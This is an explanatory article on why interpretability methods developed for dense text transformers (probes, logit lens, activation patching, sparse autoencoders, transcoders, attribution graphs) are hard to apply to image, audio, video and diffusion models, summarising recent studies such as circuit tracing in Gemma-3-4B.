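# Why multimodal, specialised and complex AI systems are hard to interpret

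## What interpretability tools assume about a model

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. Developers design the training process, but training itself sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the model does. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the mechanisms inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses a demanding definition of understanding a network: researchers must be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning or editing its mechanisms to change its behaviour.

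Most of this research studies one network at a time, but a product usually has several parts. The *model stack* is everything between a user's input and a deployed system's output. For example, a user might give an assistant a photograph of a tenancy agreement and ask when the lease ends. An encoder turns the photograph into vectors, and a language model processes them together with the question. The language model may have an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes it for legal text, and routers that send each piece of input to a different part of the network. A retrieval system may fetch the relevant statute, a calculator may work out a date, and a monitor may check the answer before the user sees it. A full explanation of the answer could involve any of these parts.

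Researchers developed most interpretability tools on text-only language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text. This design is called a dense transformer, and the tools are hard to follow without knowing how it works.

### How a dense transformer works

The first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, so a sentence of ten tokens becomes ten vectors. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard formulas. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither block overwrites the vector that it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. If x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and F stands for everything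 the layer computes, then

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

Strictly there are two additions per layer. The attention block adds its output first, and the feed-forward block works from the sum.

The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus the output of every block so far, and whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it.

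Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention block has many heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position up to and including it. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, scores how relevant that key's position is. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. This calculation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions a head draws from, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves. A mask blocks all later positions, so information only travels from left to right.

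The feed-forward block works on one position at a time:

FFN(x) = σ(x · W_in) · W_out

The first matrix compares the stream with a large set of learned patterns. The function σ, a simple nonlinearity, lets strong matches through and suppresses weak ones. The second matrix then adds a particular vector to the stream for each match. Each pattern, together with the vector it adds, is a *neuron*.

The output layer, which follows the last layer, has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its direction with the final stream. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again to get the next one.

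### Splitting a word's score into parts

Since the final stream is a sum, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, a researcher can split any word's score into one contribution per block. A model with two dimensions and one layer is enough to show it. Suppose the token's starting vector is (1,0), attention adds (0,2), and the feed-forward block adds (1,−1). The final stream is (2,1). If the output direction for some word is (1,1), its score is 2 + 1 = 3, and the pieces are:

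- starting vector: (1,0) · (1,1) = 1
- attention: (0,2) · (1,1) = 2
- feed-forward block: (1,−1) · (1,1) = 0

The contributions sum to the word's score of 3. Splitting a score this way is called *direct attribution*, and here attention supplied most of the score. The feed-forward block changed the stream but not this word's score. For a competing word with output direction (1,−1), the same three pieces contribute 1, −2 and 2, for a score of 1, so the feed-forward block reduced the first word's lead from four points to two.

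Real models rescale the stream before each block, a step called normalisation that the formulas above leave out. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except for a scale factor that varies from input to input. A more important limitation for interpretation is that direct attribution does not count indirect effects. The feed-forward block computed its output from (1,2), a vector to which attention had already contributed, so attention also had an indirect effect through that block.

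Additivity also makes it easier to measure connections between layers. An early block uses its output weights to add a vector to the stream, and a later block multiplies the stream by its input weights. The product of these two sets of weights gives the strength of the link between the blocks, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products *virtual weights*.

### Reading, removing and swapping activations

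A network's *activations* are the values it computes while it runs. Unlike its weights, they change with the input. Several tools work on activations directly.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation vector h. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · h + b, where a researcher fits w and b on labelled examples, such as passages in French and passages in other languages. A probe that does well on new passages shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that linear probes can read a wide range of properties even from untrained networks with random weights.

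The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's output layer to the stream at an intermediate depth, skipping the remaining layers. In the two-dimensional example, it gives the two words scores of 1 and 1 at the start, 3 and −1 after attention, and 3 and 1 at the end. The method makes sense because every block adds to the same vector that the output layer receives. It scores only vocabulary tokens, so it shows only what those tokens can express.

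Both of these tools only observe a model, so researchers have to intervene to find out what an activation causes. *Ablation* removes a component, or replaces its output with zero or an average, and measures what gets worse. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on individual neurons that respond to French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect something quite cleanly and still have little effect on the result, at least when it is the only one removed.

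*Activation patching* is more targeted. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", records an activation during the first run and inserts it at the matching place during the second. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses. The experiment requires both places to be in the same layer and component, and at token positions that play the same role in the two sentences.

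### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A researcher who wants to explain a whole computation, and not just test for a property chosen in advance, needs to know its parts. Neurons are hard to use as these parts because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers would like to find *features* instead, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name.

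The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks that had to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then recover it. In one experiment, the layer had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

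The simplest arrangement stores two features in one number by giving them opposite signs, so that h = f1 − f2. If f1 is 0.8 and f2 is zero, then h is 0.8. A readout that keeps only positive values correctly recovers 0.8 for the first feature from h and zero for the second from −h. If both features equal 0.8, h is zero and the readout returns zero for both. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in ten thousand.

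*Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open how far its experiments generalise to real networks. But there is good reason to expect crowding in a transformer, because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and everything those neurons pass on has to fit into the stream.

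If features overlap, methods that find at most one direction per dimension will miss most of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few features from a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions:

z = ReLU(U·h + b), ĥ = D·z + c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z measures how active one dictionary feature is, the matching column of D is that feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction. In the original recipe, training minimises

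‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the trade-off between them. Later versions often drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A *crosscoder* extends the method by learning one dictionary jointly for several layers, or for several models, so that their features can be compared.

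SAEs have produced many features that people find meaningful, but the reconstructions lose a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the output of a dictionary with 16 million features back into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The dictionary's units are also not obviously the model's units. Shi and colleagues list five things that dictionary learning presupposes: that features are linear directions, that each one is one-dimensional, that few are active at once, that each lives in a single layer, and that training finds the true set. There is evidence against several of them, or at least evidence that they do not always hold:

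- Researchers found the days of the week arranged in a circle, in a two-dimensional plane, inside small text models. A set of single directions can cover a circle but does not describe it well. (Whether the circle is a feature in its own right remains contested.)
- On artificial data with exactly two true features, a random dictionary of 1,000 features scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two.
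- One SAE feature for words that begin with "s" stayed silent on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" had taken over its role.

All three cases come from artificial data or ordinary text transformers, so some of the difficulty of interpreting models existed before anyone added images, routers or tools.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network. It does not describe the step from there to the next place, because that step usually runs through a feed-forward block, whose nonlinearity makes the link between two features depend on everything else in the input. A *transcoder* gets around this by imitating the block itself:

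TC(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

A transcoder is trained to minimise ‖FFN(x) − TC(x)‖², where x is the input to the feed-forward block, while keeping few features active. Its features are therefore steps in a computation that substitutes for the block's. It is unsettled whether this substitution reduces accuracy. According to Shi and colleagues, one group found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on small models, while another found them strictly worse on six layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

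Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build *attribution graphs*. An attribution graph is a map, for one prompt, of how features in earlier layers contribute to later features and finally to the output. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the feed-forward blocks of a model with a transcoder whose features can add to the outputs of all later blocks as well as their own. They then ran a prompt and held the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed at the values they took on that prompt. With those frozen, the influence of one active feature on the input to another is linear, and the edge between a source feature s and a target feature t has the weight

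A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between them. Suppose the source has activation 2 and adds along (0,1), and the target responds to the stream along (3, 0.5). If both sit at the same position and nothing else connects them, the virtual weight is (0,1) · (3, 0.5) = 0.5 and the edge is 1. Add up all the edges that arrive at a feature and the total is its input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. This is the two-dimensional example again, with a feature in place of the word.

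The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt had three main paths. They started at the words Digital, Analytics and Group, passed through features that promote the first letter of each word, and met at features that promote "DAG".

The substitute model is an approximation. On a set of prompts from which the researchers had removed the easy cases, the largest version for an 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original 50% of the time. To study a single prompt, they therefore add *error nodes*, which supply exactly what the transcoder missed. This guarantees that the output matches, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and on one garbled request for malware they made up almost all of the graph at the prompt's tokens. Matching outputs also don't guarantee matching mechanisms, so the researchers changed features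 and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. When they made the same change in the substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore seem more useful as a source of hypotheses than as finished explanations.

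Frozen attention leaves a larger gap. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this limitation with a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds the result to the graph.

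### What the tools take for granted

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues called it a somewhat open question how far these methods carry over to other designs. They wrote that the great majority of mechanistic work had concentrated on three families: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT (an early transformer that processes a sentence in both directions) and text models based on GPT. They also found encouraging cases, including two in which methods from transformer research worked on state-space models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary. These few successes show that the tools are not limited to transformers, but they give little evidence about which tools fail, or on which models.

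The review also raised the concern that, when nearly all the evidence comes from transformers, researchers cannot tell whether a finding applies to neural networks in general or only to transformers. Even within a transformer, dictionary methods do not apply straightforwardly to information spread across several attention heads or layers. Most work also explains the prediction of a single token, while many of the capabilities people care about unfold over many tokens.

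Each of the formulas above contains assumptions about the model, and breaking them can cause different kinds of problems. If a developer changes the weights after a researcher has trained a probe, the probe still runs, but the researcher doesn't know how much accuracy it has lost. If a model has no single additive stream, the sum in the two-dimensional example no longer applies, and someone has to derive a new one. If the input is an image, the arithmetic still works, but the labels used for text features no longer apply. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) computed attribution graphs for such a model and found that feature activations on pieces of an image, unlike those on text, had no direct interpretation.

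| Assumption | What depends on it | Design that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| There is one stream, and every block adds to it | Direct attribution, the logit lens, virtual weights | Hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones and mix them between layers |
| All parameters are active on every token | Ablations, and transcoders that imitate one feed-forward block | Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks |
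| Each token is something a person can name | Labels for features, readings from the logit lens | Models that take in images, sound or video as vectors |
| The model produces each token in one left-to-right pass, using each layer once | Attribution graphs, and comparisons between layers | Models that generate by repeated denoising; looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly |
| The model stores every earlier token individually | Attention patterns, and patching at a chosen token | Recurrent layers, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, and hybrid models that contain them |
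| The weights stay fixed | Reuse of probes, SAEs and transcoders after training them once | Fine-tuned variants and adapters |
| One model produces the answer | Any explanation that starts at the prompt and ends at the output layer | Systems that combine several models, tools and retrieved text |

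## Models that take in images, sound and video

Developers usually build a model that accepts images by joining an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. A small connecting module maps the encoder's vectors into the space that the language model uses for text, producing vectors called *image tokens*. Most audio and video models are built the same way. The language model is often an ordinary dense transformer, so its residual stream is still a sum, and the difficulty is in interpreting the vectors that enter it.

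### From a photograph to image tokens

Yang and colleagues traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The model resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels. Its vision encoder, SigLIP, divides the picture into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each patch. A pooling step merges these vectors into 256 image tokens. A decoder with 34 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions then processes the image tokens together with the text.

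The image encoder is itself a transformer. It mixes information between patches before passing anything to the decoder, so the vector at the position of a lamp may also carry information about the rest of the room. In a text model, an attribution graph starts from token vectors taken from a lookup table, so it is clear which token each vector represents. In Gemma, the graph starts from the encoder's output and does not explain how the encoder produced it.

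Pooling merges 16 patches into each token, so one token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. In a photograph of a 500-word page, each token covers about two words. Pooling also discards detail. Averaging, the simplest form of pooling, turns two patches with the vectors (2,0) and (0,2) into (1,1). Two patches that are both (1,1) have the same average, so nobody can tell from the token alone which pair produced it.

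Gemma's image tokens, unlike its text tokens, attend to one another in both directions, so Yang and colleagues had to adapt their graphs. Activation patching is also hard to apply to images because it needs matching positions. Two photographs rarely have their subjects in the same place, so an image token in one may have no counterpart in the other.

### Methods that carried over from text

In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) reviewed how far interpretability methods for text models had spread to models that combine text and images, including image generators. They concluded that the core ideas transfer without complex changes, but that the methods often need careful adaptation to produce useful explanations.

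| Method | What researchers had done with it by 2025 | Gap that the survey identified |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Tested how models merge visual and textual information | Each model needs labelled data and new classifiers |
| Logit lens | Found that objects a model invents get lower confidence than real ones | Little use on models that both read and generate images |
| Causal tracing (a form of activation patching) | Located layers that matter for answering questions about pictures | Few models and few kinds of task |
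| SAEs | Extracted features from CLIP, which matches images with captions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech | Little evidence that they can control multimodal models |
| Neuron analysis | Found neurons that turn visual information into textual concepts | Little work on how neurons interact |
| Circuit discovery | Individual causal components, but no method for whole circuits | Still an open problem |

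Some findings also differed from those on text models. In language models, the upper layers mostly hold abstract meaning. Probing studies of multimodal models found that the intermediate layers best captured how image and text relate, while the upper layers often emphasised local details or gave more weight to the text. Researchers can therefore apply a method from text models to multimodal models and reach different conclusions.

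### Finding words for image tokens

The survey listed translating visual vectors into terms people understand as a problem that needed new methods. The logit lens is poorly suited to this, because an image token in an early layer is unlikely to resemble the output direction of any word. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image tokens with words in context. They ran about three million picture captions through the language model and stored the vectors it computed for the words at several layers. To interpret an image token, LatentLens finds the stored vectors closest to it in direction and returns the corresponding words, along with the captions they appeared in. For a patch of a church tower, one match was "clocks" in a caption about a large tower.

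Across 15 models and all the layers tested, GPT-5 judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 24% with the logit lens, and 32% when the tokens were compared with the model's input vocabulary. The logit lens scored lower partly because it uses the model's output layer, which predicts what comes next. For an image token that showed the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens returned continuations such as "potato".

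The judge agreed substantially with human raters, but the standard was lenient. A token passed if any of its five best matches described something in the surrounding region, something conceptually related to it, or something elsewhere in the picture. The average share of tokens that passed ranged from 33% to 86% across six finished models that other groups had released. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced some of the low scores to a flaw in the comparison. A few stored vectors were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed this effect and raised the scores of the three worst-affected models to roughly 50–80% across their layers.

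So most image tokens seem to have at least a rough name. But Krojer and colleagues have not studied whether these readings have any bearing on the models' answers.

### Tracing circuits in Gemma

To find out how Gemma gets from image tokens to an answer, Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the decoder's 34 feed-forward blocks. The training data consisted of 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned pictures from the ImageNet collection and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers. Each transcoder had about 164,000 features, of which at most 48 could be active on any token. The group measured how well it imitated its block by the fraction of variance unexplained:

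FVU = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the block's real output, ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction and ȳ is the average output. FVU is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a transcoder that always outputs the average. Transcoders trained on the mixture had a lower FVU in every layer than those trained on text alone, with the largest gap in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model integrates visual information there. However, they tested each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the gap could also mean that image tokens are easier to reconstruct.

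Results were worse in the early layers, where a large share of the features were *dead*, meaning they almost never activated. Yang and colleagues suggest that these layers may hold densely packed vectors from the encoder, or may need a much larger dictionary. They expected to find colours and simple patterns in these layers, but had no reliable way to extract them.

Labelling the features required a new step because a feature's strongest example might be image token 137 of a photograph, which a person can't read as they would a word. The group therefore used the encoder's attention to estimate which parts of the picture each token drew on. In each of the encoder's last few layers, they averaged the attention weights of the most sharply focused heads and added a term for what each patch keeps of itself. They then multiplied the resulting tables of weights together. If patch A takes half its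 weight from patch B, and B takes half of its own from patch C one layer earlier, C contributes a quarter of A's weight through that path. The result is a heat map over the picture. To label a feature, a person looks at the heat maps for its strongest examples and works out what they have in common.

The heat maps show where the encoder attended, but not what information it moved, and Yang and colleagues report that they sometimes miss the relevant region. Labelling is also slow. Computing the examples for about 1,000 features, roughly the number in one graph, took 20 hours on an H100 GPU. One picture supplies 256 tokens, but in the worst cases these reveal no more about a feature than a single text token would. To make the labels clearer, the group added 20 to 100 pictures related to the prompt, such as 30 pictures of sea otters. This helped, but it may also have made some labels too narrow,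 because a feature for wet fur looks like a feature for otters in a set of otter pictures.

Finally, the researchers grouped features with similar functions by hand and added up the edges between the groups to produce a simplified graph, which they call a circuit. The circuit for a picture of a sea otter included a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and one for creatures with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs. Another feature represented the Pacific coasts where sea otters live.

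When the model processed a picture of Mars, general planet features activated more specific ones, and then a feature for both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. This last feature had the most influence on the answer. Planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. To test the circuit, the group suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on those from the circuit for a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth.

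The third prompt was a picture of an unfinished sum, 1 + 2. It activated features for small numerals, for objects in groups of three and for the part of a chart's axis near 3. Yang and colleagues infer that the model does part of the sum visually, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. They also found features for mathematical operations in higher layers and suspect that these perform the calculation. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell features that carry out a sum from features that represent its result.

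The group made all of these interventions in a substitute model built with the transcoders. Effects in a substitute can differ from those in the original, as they did in the work on text, so the switch from Mars to Earth is weaker evidence about Gemma itself. The group also judged the effects by inspection, without a quantitative test, and studied only one model.

### The sixth finger

When given an image of a hand with six fingers, Gemma answers that there are five. Yang and colleagues give two accounts of this error that don't quite match. In the main text, they describe a competition in which the visual features for "6" drop to the level of those for unrelated numbers while strong hand features activate "five". In the appendix, they report that they found no feature for six in the graph. The score for "6" was no higher than for "7" or "1", and a visual feature that combined a hand with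 the number five led directly to the answer.

The right fix depends on where the information is lost. If the encoder does not register the extra finger, the decoder cannot count it, and developers would need a better encoder. If the image tokens do contain the sixth finger, the decoder does not use that information. Yang and colleagues lean towards the encoder as the cause, partly because features for groups of three were active in the addition example and no comparable features appeared in the finger example. But they did not decompose the encoder, and their graph starts at its output, so it cannot show whether the encoder lost the information. A probe trained to read the number of fingers from the image tokens would be a simple first test.

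### Transcoders and SAEs on the same model

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) also worked on Gemma-3-4B, and compared transcoders with SAEs. Both had 40,960 features per layer, kept the 64 strongest and were trained on 500 million tokens. Their reconstruction errors were nearly identical, with an average FVU of 0.049 for the transcoders and 0.048 for the SAEs. Any difference between their explanations is therefore unlikely to come from reconstruction accuracy.

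The group used each method to find the parts of a picture that mattered for a particular word in its caption. They scored each image patch by adding up, over all its features and layers,

a × (d · g)

where a is a feature's activation, d is the direction it writes to, and g is the gradient, the direction in which a small change would raise the word's score fastest. They then blanked the patches with the highest scores. In their examples, blanking the transcoders' choices tended to reduce the word's probability more than blanking the SAEs' choices. They present this through individual pictures and give no average, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

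A control experiment paired photographs with questions that do not depend on them, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Blanking the top patches changed almost nothing, but that would be true however the patches were chosen, since no part of the photograph matters to the answer. The graphs are better evidence because they showed very few links between the image and the answer.

Damianos and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph could reveal a hallucination, an answer that the picture does not support. They took 150 of Gemma's responses, 100 of them hallucinated, and trained a simple classifier on five measurements of the graphs, such as how far apart the connected tokens were. It reached an AUC of 0.68, which means it scores a random hallucinated response higher than a random correct one 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The measurements contain some signal, but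 it's far too weak for a reliable detector.

The features were less tidy than Yang and colleagues' term for them, "monosemantic", suggests. Only 4 of the 40,960 features responded to a single token, and about half responded to between 21 and 100. Responding to a single token is a strict test, because a good feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "dogs" and "puppy". But related words are a less likely explanation for the 45 features that were active for all 2,413 tokens in the sample.

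### Inside the vision encoder

Researchers can apply the same tools to the encoder. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on two vision encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, to study how an encoder recognises an abstract idea such as anger in a simple icon. They hypothesised that it relies on concrete things that stand for the idea, such as fire or an upset face.

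In CLIP, features for colours and shapes had most of the influence at every depth, but the share of features for objects and abstract ideas grew in later layers. When an icon contained printed text, many paths led from shapes to features for text, which suggests that CLIP gets the answer partly by reading it. Human raters checked 300 of the links between a concrete feature and an abstract word. Of the links on which a majority agreed, 75% showed a specific relation between the feature and the word, compared with 23% for mismatched pairs. Adding strong noise to the features on the most influential paths cut the probability of the right word about sevenfold when it disrupted half of the measured influence. The same noise in random features had a far smaller effect.

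These circuits do not show where anything is in an icon, because Ding and colleagues averaged the features over all its patches. Each transcoder kept 1,024 features active in a layer with 768 dimensions, which is much less sparse than the 48 that Yang and colleagues allowed. Icons are also far simpler than photographs. Still, the study makes it plausible that someone could trace an error like the six-finger one back through the encoder. Doing so would require joining a circuit in the encoder to one in the decoder, across the pooling step, which neither group attempted.

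### Features shared by text and pictures

If a model used the same feature for the word "dog" and for a picture of one, researchers could reuse much of what they have learned about text features. Yang and colleagues found that features in Gemma covered both how something looks and what it means only from around layer 20. Most earlier features responded to one or the other, although a few for numerals seemed to combine them. Krojer and colleagues found signs of a much earlier connection. Image tokens already resembled text when they entered the language model, and the text vectors they resembled most came from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16.

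These results can both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because they come from different models and measure different things. The text vector nearest to an image token can correspond to the right word even if the two vectors are not very close. A transcoder feature is shared only if it becomes active on both image and text tokens. Image tokens could therefore point roughly towards the right words from the start, while the decoder still processes them with separate features for many layers.

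Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports features shared between written descriptions and two kinds of drawing made entirely of text: faces built from keyboard characters, and SVG code, which specifies a picture as a list of shapes. In Claude models, one SAE feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to "@" signs used as eyes in a text face and to circles used as eyes in SVG code. An "@" activated the feature when it was below the outline of a head, but not on its own. The order of the code also mattered. In one person's drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes and activated no nose features, but nose features did activate when that code was moved after the eyes.

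The team also changed features while Claude was drawing. Suppressing a feature that promotes the word "smile" turned a smiling face into a frowning one, with a straight mouth at intermediate strengths. Strengthening a "cat" feature added ears and whiskers. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. They suggest that the same feature can represent a concept across very different written forms. But the model never received any pixels, so the results do not show that image tokens would activate the same features.

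### Sound

Researchers have mostly observed activations in audio models without changing them, according to *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026). That study replaces a recording with silence, then patches in activations from the original recording to see which ones restore the answer. Silence of the same length would give each position in the recording a counterpart, which a different recording might not. *AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026) labels SAE features in audio models by collecting the clips that represent each feature and captioning them automatically. It then checks the resulting names with human listeners and by steering.

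*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026), the most detailed of the recent audio studies, examines why audio language models often miss tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. The encoder might lose the tone, or the language model might misread it, or represent it correctly but fail to use it. The same kind of question remained open in the six-finger case. To separate these possibilities, Peng and Nuchged tested four models on recordings with the same or nearly the same words but a different delivery, such as a sentence spoken as a question and as a statement.

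The researchers first used probes on the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model. Because probes can extract a surprising amount of information from untrained networks, they compared the results with probes on randomly initialised encoders. In three of the models, the probes identified emotions with 69–92% accuracy and distinguished questions from statements with 71–81% accuracy, both well above the untrained baseline. The fourth model, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, lost much of the emotional information before it reached the language model.

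They then applied the logit lens at the position where the answer begins. In 8 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, it could tell the categories apart in the late layers. To see how much of this information reached the answers, they compared three conditions:

recovery = (audio − transcript) / (described − transcript)

Each term is the model's recall, the share of cases in a category that it identifies. "Transcript" means the model received only the words, and "described" means it also received a written description of the tone. On questions and statements, three of the models recovered 30–36% of the possible gain. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered none of it and answered "statement" for every clip, even though its late layers separated the two classes perfectly. Peng and Nuchged classed 7 of the 11 combinations as cases in which the model represents the tone but underuses it.

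Intervening on these late layers can change the answer. When the researchers added a direction that pointed from one category to the other, such as from neutral to angry, the answers shifted as predicted in all 18 comparisons. In one model, the share of angry clips it recognised rose from 37% to 100%. Changing 33 to 102 SAE features had a similar effect in 17 of the 18 comparisons. But a strong enough intervention also caused errors on some clips from the opposite category, so it biases the model towards an answer and does not repair its use of tone. It also does not explain why the model gives the signal so little weight.

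### Video

Models that handle video often start as image models. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) notes that video models that add sound may inherit a bias towards visual input, and says mechanistic research on multimodal models is at an early stage. Video also multiplies the number of tokens. The main model studied in *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) uses 144 tokens for each of eight frames, or 1,152 in total. The answer to a question about a video may also depend on a change between frames, which no single token contains.

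Kim and colleagues used *attention knockout*, which stops one group of tokens from drawing on another. They set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the resulting weights are zero. When they stopped frames from drawing on earlier frames in the first 16 layers, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell by 18% for changes of scene and by 61% for counting moving objects. In one example, the model's answer for the direction of a sphere moving to the right changed from right to left. Blocking these connections had much less effect on the original image model, so the dependence on earlier frames seems to come from the later training on video.

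Further knockouts showed that information took a fairly consistent route. In the early and middle layers, it passed from the video to the words of the question, especially those of the correct multiple-choice option. It then moved to the last token, where the probability of the right answer rose sharply from about layer 20. The group tested this route by removing every attention connection outside it, which left 42% of the connections. The score on a video benchmark fell only from 51.5 to 51.2. Removing the same number of connections at random lowered it to 40.1.

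The map shows which groups of tokens pass information on but not which features carry it, though it still helped locate errors. On questions about opposite actions, such as putting on or taking off a jacket, the route from the video to the answer looked much the same whether the model was right or wrong, which suggests that the errors began earlier, while the model was combining the frames. For some wrong answers, blocking attention between frames made the error less likely, so the model had probably drawn the wrong information from other frames. For others, blocking made the error more likely, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had relied on what it could see in a still image.

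## Models that generate by repeated denoising

The vision and audio models above generate their answers one token at a time. Diffusion models instead start with noise or blanks in every position and improve the whole output over several steps, running the same network at each step. Diffusion is the leading approach to generating images from text, and some language models now use it too. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes text diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters, but the models in the interpretability studies below have at most 8 billion.

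### How denoising works

To train a text diffusion model, developers replace a random share of the tokens in a passage with a mask token, which stands for a blank. The network learns to predict the missing words from whatever remains. If t is the share of masked tokens, the loss for a passage is

loss = (1/t) · Σ −log p(original token)

where the sum covers only the masked positions. Dividing by t stops passages with few blanks from counting less than passages with many.

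Generation starts with the prompt followed by a row of blanks. At each step, the network predicts a word for every blank at once. The sampler, the procedure that controls generation, keeps some of these predictions and turns the rest back into blanks. To complete "The cat sat" with three more words, the model might fix "on" in the first step, "mat" in the second and "the" in the third. It can use "mat" when choosing "the" because its attention covers later words as well as earlier ones.

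An image model starts from random noise instead of blanks. FLUX.1[schnell], a generator from Black Forest Labs, works on a compressed version of the picture and removes the noise in four steps. It receives the prompt and the current noise level at every step, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels.

### The same layer at different steps

Ordinary language models also run repeatedly, once for each new token, but they compute the vectors at each position only once, and later words can't change them. A diffusion model recomputes every position at every step, so the vectors at a position can keep changing even after the sampler has fixed its word. The same layer processes a nearly blank sequence in the first steps and nearly finished text in the last, and a feature may not mean the same thing in both.

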